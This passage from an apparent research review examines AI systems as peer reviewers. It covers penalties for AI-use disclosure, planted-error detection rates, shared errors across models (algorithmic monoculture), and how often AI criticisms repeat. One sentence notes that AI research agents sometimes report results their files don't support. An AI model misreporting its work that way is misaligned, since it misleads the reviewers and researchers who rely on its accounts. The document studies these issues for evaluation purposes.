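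The prestige effect is probably real for many models but small, at least on the scores a conference would use. Hiding the authors' names should prevent most of it, but GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* articles, whose earlier versions had circulated before publication. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising them.

### AI-use statements

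ICLR 2027 requires every submission to include a section describing how its authors used AI. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested whether this section affects an AI reviewer's rating. They used up to nine versions of each of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, changing only the text of that section.

The main versions described no AI use, help with writing, help with code, help with the research, a research agent that planned and ran the experiments, and an AI that did all the work. The researchers based most of the wording on real statements. Of the 160 they read, 61 described help with writing or similar tasks, 37 described help with code, 37 described help with the research, and 24 described AI working more independently. None reported that no AI was used or that AI wrote the entire paper.

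Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, is a "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Ratings ran from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two. The language models gave only a rating in one test and wrote a review first in another.

The reviewers disagreed widely even when every paper carried the "no AI" statement. The table shows their average ratings and how those ratings changed with the two strongest statements. The figures for language models come from the test without a written review.

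| Reviewer | Average rating, "no AI" | Papers rated weak accept or better | Change with "research agent" | Change with "AI did all the work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% | −0.13 | −0.45 |

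Replacing Haiku with Jev as the reviewer would raise the average rating by almost 4.5 points, far more than any penalty for using a research agent. A conference could correct for Jev's leniency, but the models also ranked the papers differently. Correlations between the rankings of pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's rating. The average changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and no 95% confidence interval extended below −0.21. These reviewers therefore seem unlikely to lower a paper's rating much because its authors disclosed such help.

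The statement that AI did all the work lowered every reviewer's average rating, whether or not the reviewer wrote a review first. The research-agent statement had a significant effect only on Jev, Sonnet and Argon. Jev's drop of 0.11 points was significant while Flash's larger drop of 0.14 was not, largely because Jev is so consistent. Its two reviews of a paper gave different ratings only about one time in 20.

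Writing a review before giving a rating often reduced the penalty. Flash's penalty for papers attributed entirely to AI fell from 4.12 points to 0.51, and Argon's penalty for the research agent fell from 0.48 to 0.32. A reviewer that has just listed a paper's strengths and weaknesses may rely on them more when it chooses a rating, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

The wording might explain part of the effect. Every statement describing AI use said the authors accepted responsibility for the content, except the one saying AI did everything. The research-agent statement was also more explicit than most real ones. Leysen and colleagues used one wording for each level of AI use and ran the language models with little reasoning, so other wordings or settings could produce different penalties.

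It is debatable whether AI reviewers are wrong to penalise the use of a research agent. The inspection of agent-written papers in the previous section showed that AI agents sometimes report results their files don't support, so a reviewer who can't see the files has some reason for doubt. But Leysen and colleagues point out that their reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything. The penalty also rewards authors who understate what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences require the statement but withhold it from the AI reviewer, which seems sensible, especially if someone else checks the code and data.

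### From a lower rating to a rejection

A small change in ratings can have a large or a negligible effect on which papers a conference accepts. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rated all 150 papers with the "no AI" statement, and the conference accepted the top 27.4%, or 41 papers. They then switched one accepted paper at a time to the research-agent statement and used its new rating, leaving the other papers unchanged. The paper lost its place if it now ranked below the best rejected paper.

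Some papers would lose their place on a second reading anyway. To account for this, the researchers repeated the test with a second "no AI" review of each accepted paper:

effect of the statement = share rejected with the statement − share rejected on re-review alone

Without a written review, the statement caused Sonnet to reject a further 18% of its accepted papers (95% confidence interval 7 to 33) and Argon a further 16% (8 to 24). After a written review, the figures were 10% for Sonnet, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and 8% for Argon. Jev rejected a further 13%.

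Jev's result depended heavily on how the researchers turned its output into a rating. The 13% comes from using the rating Jev gave the highest probability. When the researchers used a probability-weighted average, like the soft ratings in the prestige study, a further 77% of the accepted papers lost their place because of the statement. The weighted average took 111 different values, compared with at most six for the ordinary rating, which left many papers just above the cutoff. The statement lowered the average for 144 of the 150 papers, and a small drop was enough to push most of the accepted ones below the cutoff.

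An average of several human scores would also have finer steps than a single score, so a conference that combines reviews can't assume that rounding will remove a small bias. But a penalty that took the same number of points from every paper would leave the ranking unchanged. The simulation shows the disadvantage to one author who discloses using a research agent when nobody else does.

The lower rating doesn't show how many papers a real conference would reject, because that also depends on how several reviewers and an area chair respond to it. They might discount it or be influenced by it. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement changes a human reviewer's rating, so it is unclear whether AI reviewers are worse in this respect than the people they would replace.

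### Planted errors

A reviewer that gave every paper a 7 would pass every test described so far, so researchers also plant errors in papers to see whether the reviewer detects them.

Alharbi's two models missed most of the contradictions inserted for this test. A language model proposed contradictions for 55 papers, such as changing a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results, and Alharbi kept 145 that a careful reader could detect. The models found 12.1% of these, or 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper. They found fewer when given the figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

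Other models do better, but their results vary widely. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals had published in 2026. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the weakest model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest detected 60.5%.

The models also recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles, all of which had passed peer review. Hamroun counts this as a failure to recognise good work, which is a little harsh, since published articles have faults too and a reviewer could reasonably ask for changes. The variation between models is harder to justify, with one recommending major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them.

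Human reviewers are not good at finding planted errors either. In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and training helped little. Those trials used different papers and different errors, so their results are only loosely comparable with Hamroun's figures. Gomenyuk (2026), reporting for the Russian science site *N + 1*, describes a direct comparison on clinical studies in which language models found methodological errors better than people did and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

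The most detailed audit of error detection is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026). They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to obvious. Most altered copies contained four errors. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered copies and an unaltered one, so the researchers could also count false alarms.

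These are the shares of planted errors that some of the systems found:

| System | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
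| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |

The instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Claude Code could run programs and download cited papers in both configurations. With the one-sentence prompt, it only read the astrophysics papers and wrote its reviews. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 substantial scripts to check the papers but still never downloaded a cited paper.

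Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves cited papers. In astrophysics, it found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have already learned the literature. A shorter version of the detailed prompt also brought GPT-5.5 close to Skepthical's overall detection rate in both fields.

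Clearly false objections were fairly rare. On the unaltered astrophysics papers, they made up less than 9% of the objections from every system except two small models trained on reviews or error detection. In machine learning, the share rose to between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with detailed instructions. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an area chair should check an AI reviewer's mathematical objections before relying on them.

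### Whether the judges favoured their own family

Zubeldia and colleagues had three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decide by majority vote whether a review had found an error. If each judge had credited reviews by models from its own company too generously, the detection rates would be too high.

For each of eight AI reviewers that used only one company's models, the researchers took the detection rate measured by the judge from the same company and subtracted the average rate measured by the other two judges. A positive difference would suggest favouritism, but the average was −1.37 percentage points in astrophysics (95% confidence interval −2.41 to −0.39) and −0.17 in machine learning (−0.97 to +0.66). Correcting for each judge's general leniency barely changed either figure. The judges therefore did not inflate the results of reviewers built on their own company's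 models, although other experiments have found that LLM judges favour their own output.

The difference probably arises because each judge had a record of the planted error and only had to decide whether the review mentioned it, which left little room for personal preference. Pairs of judges agreed closely on these verdicts (correlations of at least 0.90), but much less on whether general objections to the unaltered papers were false alarms (0.32 to 0.58). The researchers did not test for favouritism in the false-alarm verdicts.

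The test can't detect a preference that all three judges share. As a partial check, one of the researchers assessed the reviews of one astrophysics paper without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the judges had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

### Errors that are hard to plant

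A planted error is easiest to score when it contradicts something else in the paper, but many real problems leave no contradiction. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting information. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. A reviewer has to know what a paper should contain to notice an omission, and omissions such as missing controls or undisclosed analyses can be more serious than a wrong digit.

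Some audits may also overstate how well AI reviewers detect errors, because the original paper is available online. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which inserts contradictions into papers automatically, warns that a system could find the original manuscript and compare the two versions. A reviewer can't do that with a genuine error, since no corrected version exists.

Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that planted-error tests have little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. Journal authors usually have to answer every comment, and Li describes an AI-generated review with more than 30 comments. A planted-error test gives such a review full credit if one comment identifies the error, but doesn't measure whether an author or editor would notice that comment or how much work the others would cause. Li found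 no study of how AI reviews affect a normal cycle of review and revision.

Detection rates also don't show whether AI reviewers find the same errors. If two reviewers each find 50 of 100 errors, both score 50%, but together they could have found anywhere from 50 to 100. Litvak's systems found 93 errors between them, 22 more than the best system alone, so using several AI reviewers helped. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also have added up. And because planted errors have known answers, the result can't show whether AI reviewers disagree about which questions are interesting or which methods are acceptable.

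## How shared errors affect which papers are accepted

Conferences ask several people to review each paper so that reviewers can offset one another's mistakes. This works only if they make different mistakes. If all four reviewers of a paper miss the same flaw, the area chair learns no more about it than from a single review that missed it.

### What a panel adds to one reviewer

Suppose each of n reviewers gives a score equal to the paper's true quality plus an error. The errors have the same variance, s², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. If r is 0, one reviewer's error tells us nothing about another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the panel's average score is then:

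variance = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding reviewers shrinks (1 − r)/n but leaves r untouched. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of fully independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With four reviewers, the effective number is 4/1.3 = 3.1 at r = 0.1 and 4/2.5 = 1.6 at r = 0.5. This number stays below 1/r however many reviewers a conference adds, so at r = 0.5 even a hundred reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

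The correlation here is between reviewers' errors, not their scores. Two excellent reviewers will give similar scores because both judge the papers accurately, and their few errors may be unrelated. Measuring how much of reviewers' agreement comes from shared errors requires separate evidence of the papers' quality.

### When one algorithm serves many decision-makers

A shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than each person it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple job market with two firms and one pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

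Suppose there are three candidates and only one is worth hiring. The algorithm ranks her first 57.1% of the time, second 28.6% and last 14.3%. If both firms use it, they hire the top two candidates on the same list, so one of them gets her 85.7% of the time. Each firm's own evaluator is slightly worse and ranks her first only 54.6% of the time. But if the first firm misses her, the other firm has a fresh ranking, which puts her above the remaining candidate 70.6% of the time:

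chance that one of the firms hires her = 54.6% + 45.4% × 70.6% = 86.7%

The firms would therefore do slightly better together with the less accurate evaluators. Yet neither would give up the algorithm, because a firm that did so alone would reduce its own chance of hiring her from 42.9% to 42.4%. (These figures assume the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.)

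The general theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its runner-up. Second, a firm that hires later must be better off when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then however accurate the firms' evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them with worse candidates overall.

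The result doesn't hold if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, because its accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion. The result also depends on the kind of error. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place in a ranking by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With another common type of error and 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

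The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, the shared algorithm reduces the total value of the firms' hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each gets an average value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that firms choosing their advice selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that every source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. There is no such guarantee if advice can be arbitrarily biased. A strong preference for AI text could break the ordering condition whenever a model wrote the weaker of two papers.

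This job market is more like several conferences choosing from the same pool of papers than four reviewers scoring one paper. Authors can currently submit a wrongly rejected paper elsewhere and get a fresh reading. If the next conference relies on the same AI reviewer, it is likely to repeat the mistake.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Language models tend to make the same errors on questions with known answers, so using models from several companies may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company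 had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of agreement that subtracts the amount expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from a different company may therefore still favour models similar to itself.

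Both studies assume that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. But people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error. Researchers need to compare models with people to tell whether models share errors unusually often.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares shared errors among AI models with those among people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of the 100 people who had answered the same question. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). On this and two similar datasets,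 ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9% of those.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority human answer is treated as correct. If the models all read an ambiguous sentence in a defensible but less popular way, they are counted as sharing an error. Mixing models from different families barely helped, since errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less extreme result, in which ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

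Correlated errors can make a panel worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often produced a different answer.

The best evidence of an effect on whole rankings is a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms ranking at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This shows that the models' rankings overlap. It doesn't measure how many good applicants they missed, because 20 firms that ranked perfectly would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%.

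### Scores at ICLR 2026

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15, but the human reviewers' scores for the same papers had a similarly low correlation with one another (0.14, or 0.18 across the whole conference). A model's score was therefore about as good a guide to a human reviewer's score as another human's was. The two models agreed more closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.49, although with 60 papers the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.27 to 0.66.

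A rough calculation shows how much of that agreement could be shared error. Suppose human reviewers agree only because they perceive quality, and their errors are unrelated to the models' errors. Quality then accounts for 0.15²/0.14 = 0.16 of the models' 0.49. The models share the remaining 0.33 with each other but not with people. If all of it is error, the correlation between their errors is 0.33/(1 − 0.16) = 0.39, and four such reviewers would be worth 1.8 independent ones. But the 0.33 could also include real merits and flaws that both models noticed and people overlooked.

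If AI and human errors are unrelated, replacing one human reviewer with a model could improve a panel, even though replacing all of them with models would make it worse. The table is based on the assumptions that all reviewers are equally accurate and that the correlation between their errors is 0.1 for two people, 0.4 for two models and 0 for a person and a model.

| AI reviewers on a panel of four | Effective number of independent reviewers |
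|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 |

The first AI reviewer adds no benefit if its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with human errors. A conference can't control the mix of human and AI judgement when reviewers consult models without saying so.

Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the AUC was 0.822 for human reviews and 0.710 for reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. AUC is the probability that a random accepted paper has a higher average score than a random rejected one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 0.5.

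Much of this gap seems to come from the number of reviews, though they present it as a practical cost of algorithmic monoculture. Most ICLR reviews were not AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more scores and was less noisy. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human reviews and 0.751 for AI reviews, a gap of 0.047 instead of 0.112.

The comparison is also partly circular, because area chairs used the human scores to help make those decisions. If area chairs gave the AI-generated reviews less weight, the AI scores would have a lower AUC even if they were just as accurate as the human scores.

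A low AUC isn't evidence of shared errors, since a single inaccurate reviewer would have one too. A better test of monoculture would be whether adding a second AI review improves the prediction less than adding a second human one. Combining all the reviews gave the highest AUC, 0.884 on the 8,015 papers. This suggests the AI reviews contained some information the human ones lacked, though area chairs had seen both.

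### How the choice of model sets the standard

Two AI reviewers can rank papers in the same order but accept different numbers of them. If one scores three papers 3, 5 and 7 and the other scores them 1, 3 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly. But if papers need a score of at least 5 to be accepted, the first reviewer accepts two and the second accepts one.

Real AI reviewers can differ by this much or more. In the study of AI-use statements, the most lenient reviewer's average rating was almost 4.5 points above the strictest one's. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* compared scores for 300 ICLR 2026 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accepted papers a median of 8 and rejected ones a median of 6, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave them medians of 6 and 4. Gemini therefore typically scored rejected papers as high as the other two scored accepted ones. None of the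 three models gave significantly different scores to papers chosen for talks and those chosen for posters. Human reviewers did, but their scores had helped decide which papers got talks.

Severity can change just as much when a company updates its model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference had made its decisions. The models used the official scale, on which 3 means weak acceptance and 4 clear acceptance. These are some of the results for a sample of 24 papers, with a few reviews excluded:

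| Reviewer | Share of reviews scoring 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |

Anthropic released all five Opus versions between February and September 2026. In a larger random sample of 183 submissions, 62% of papers scored 3 or 4 with Opus 4.6 and 10% did with Opus 5.5. Switching to Opus 5.5 moved 95 papers below the threshold and none above it.

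Telling the models how strict to be did not help. When Guo told them to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 gave those scores to 92% of the sample and Opus 5.5 to 12%.

Part of the change came from the criticisms. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews of 79 papers, then had each version rate the papers from the written criticisms alone. Replacing the older criticisms with the newer ones lowered the share of papers scoring 3 or 4 by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, produced the same drop. When condensed, the newer reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer weaknesses and 87% of the older ones, so the newer version doesn't seem to have become harsher by inventing problems.

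The rankings changed much less. Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the two versions' percentiles had a correlation of 0.73. Each version's top 30% contained 17 papers, and about 12 papers were in both groups. A conference would therefore avoid most of the change in severity if it accepted a fixed share of papers and used one version throughout, but not if it carried over last year's threshold.

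The problem is harder to deal with when reviewers use different models. If one of a paper's four reviewers copies the score of a model that scores papers two points higher than the others, the paper's average rises by half a point. The conference could correct for this if it knew which model each reviewer had used, but it usually doesn't know.

Percentiles may also be more accurate than ratings. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, while a third human reviewer's scores correlated at 0.23 with that average. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to +0.42, so the model probably matched the average better than the third reviewer did. Guo has registered further tests against ICLR's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

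### Whether people share errors too

One reply to the monoculture argument is that human reviewers are not very independent either. They read the same papers, learn the same standards and follow the same fashions, so several of them may reject an unfashionable idea for the same bad reason. The estimate of 0.39 for the models' error correlation was based on the assumption that human reviewers agree only because they perceive quality. If half of their agreement came from shared fashion instead, the same calculation would give error correlations of about 0.25 for models and 0.08 for people. Models may also have learned human fashions from their training data. In that case, some of the agreement between people and models would be shared error too, and the calculation would understate the models' error correlation.

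Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while a model repeats its errors wherever people use it. They add that a trick that fools one human reviewer may not fool the next. The point about tricks seems right, but how far human errors cancel out depends on how much of that error is shared, which they can't measure with their data. Fashions among human reviewers at least tend to change gradually and differ between fields, whereas an update to a popular model could change the standard for thousands of papers at once, as Guo's results suggest.

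To settle the question, researchers would need several human reviews and several reviews by known models for each of a few hundred papers. They would also need a measure of quality that none of the reviewers had influenced. Planted errors are the most practical choice, because researchers can record which reviewers missed each one and calculate how strongly the misses correlate between two people, two models, or a person and a model. Replicating both accepted and rejected papers would test more of what matters in research, but it would take years. Citations would be a poor substitute, since they may reflect the same fashions that influence reviewers.

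## Whether AI reviewers raise different criticisms

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score but find quite different faults in it. Authors revise their papers in response to those faults, and area chairs weigh them, so a conference also needs to know whether different AI reviewers make the same criticisms. Researchers have measured this in two main ways, which can give different answers.

### Text similarity and critique overlap

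Text similarity compares whole reviews. An embedding model converts each review into a long list of numbers, and texts with related content and wording get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between lists a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1. Unrelated reviews score well above 0 because they share a format and a field. The score doesn't distinguish reviews that raise the same problems from reviews that use the same stock phrases.

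Critique overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, regardless of wording, divided by the number in the review that lists fewer. If one review lists 7 problems, another lists 8, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/7, or about 14%. Large studies use a language model to decide when two differently worded complaints are the same problem.

Some results use a third measure, pair share, which is the share of all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each review, that match. If one review makes 7 criticisms and the other makes 8, there are 56 pairs. One shared criticism then gives a pair share of 1.8%, but a critique overlap of 14%.

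### Similar wording

Baumann and colleagues measured text similarity across all 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 papers, using Pangram's labels to identify AI-generated reviews. Pairs of fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for pairs of other reviews. The difference is highly statistically significant, but almost any difference would be, because the 15,899 AI-generated reviews form about 126 million pairs. If both sets of similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-generated reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews only about 58% of the time.

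The gap was much larger in the researchers' simulation, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, and human reviews 0.811. By the same calculation, two AI reviews would be more alike than two human reviews about 85% of the time. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for human reviewers.

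The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on a real conference, because every AI review came from the same software and instructions. Real reviewers who use AI have various models and prompts, and some edit the result. But the comparison group of real reviews included AI-assisted ones, which would shrink the measured gap.

Some of the similarity is in phrasing. GPT-5.1 wrote "if not, can you comment on" in reviews of 13.3% of the papers, and Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7%. The most common human phrases appeared for fewer than 1%. But the gap within papers widened when Baumann and colleagues kept only the weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate in the summaries doesn't explain it. Gusev cites *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou and colleagues, 2026), which similarly found that AI-generated reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do.

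Text similarity is still a poor substitute for counting shared problems. Gusev measured both at ICLR, using a similarity scale where 0 meant as similar as reviews of different papers in the same area and 1 meant identical. Similarity between reviews of the same paper rose from 0.53 in 2020 to 0.57 in 2023, before reviewers had ChatGPT, and reached 0.65 in 2026. It barely changed in 2027, when the overlap in the problems reviewers raised grew most.

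### The quality of individual criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and the pre-review manuscripts were also public, so the AI reviewers could read what the human reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the papers as agents that could open supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each could raise up to five criticisms per paper.

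A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had at least some significance, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism fully positive if it was correct, had the top significance rating and came with enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper. These are averages across papers:

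| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher rate of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human (p = 0.009), while the other two models had about the same rate as that human. All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but the models' correct criticisms tended to be more important.

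The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter test for AI. A reviewer limited to five has a reason to leave out minor points. Human reviewers made 8.8 criticisms on average, and each minor one lowered the share of their criticisms rated fully positive. The top-rated humans received more fully positive ratings in total, 544 against 259 for GPT-5.2.

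The scientists' verdicts on whole reviews were also closer than the rates suggest. They judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human in 48.6% of comparisons, and that each of the other models did so in just under a third. GPT-5.2's result is still strong, because papers had about three human reviewers each, and a fourth of the same standard would be the best of the four about a quarter of the time. However, the 48.6% includes ties.

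Significance was the hardest thing to rate. When a second scientist rated the same criticisms, the two agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. The AI criticisms also had a distinctive format, with a claim followed by quotations and comments, so the scientists could presumably recognise them.

According to the scientists' comments, the AI reviewers were diligent but lacked a specialist's sense of what is normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN customarily keep within the collaboration. Claude objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper included an equation and several lines on the correction. The scientists often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and inspecting the authors' code. One scientist said that inspecting code took too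 long to do regularly.

### Repetition between AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, two complaints about missing error bars in the same figure would match, but a complaint about the figure's error bars would not match one about its colours.

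About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers and 5% of pairs from one of each. This is convincing evidence that AI reviewers raise the same criticisms as each other more often than human reviewers do, but the true difference is smaller than sevenfold.

One reason is that the AI reviews had shorter lists, averaging 4.2 criticisms against 8.8 for the human reviews. If every criticism in one list matched exactly one in the other, 24% of the pairs (1/4.2) would match for two AI reviews, but only 11% for two human reviews. Allowing for this, AI reviewers shared at most about 88% of their criticisms (0.21 × 4.2), about three and a half times the 25.8% that the researchers counted directly for human reviewers.

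Another reason is the correction for GPT-5.4's mistakes. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of real matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The researchers corrected for both errors:

corrected share = (observed share − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032)

The unrounded corrected estimates of 3.4% and 20.9% imply that GPT-5.4 matched about 6% of the human pairs and 21% of the AI pairs. The correction nearly halved the human figure and left the AI figure almost unchanged. It relied on about three false matches in the labelled set, so one more or one fewer would have moved the human figure by more than a percentage point.

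Replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer had little effect on variety. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 25.8% that another human raised. The table uses the match rates for each kind of pair to estimate the average for a panel of three, assuming any AI reviewers on it are different models.

| AI reviewers on a panel of three | Average share of pairs that match |
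|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 20.9% |

Most of the repetition appears only when a second AI reviewer joins. This fits the calculation in the previous section, in which the first AI reviewer improved a panel's scores but a panel made up entirely of AI reviewers made them worse.

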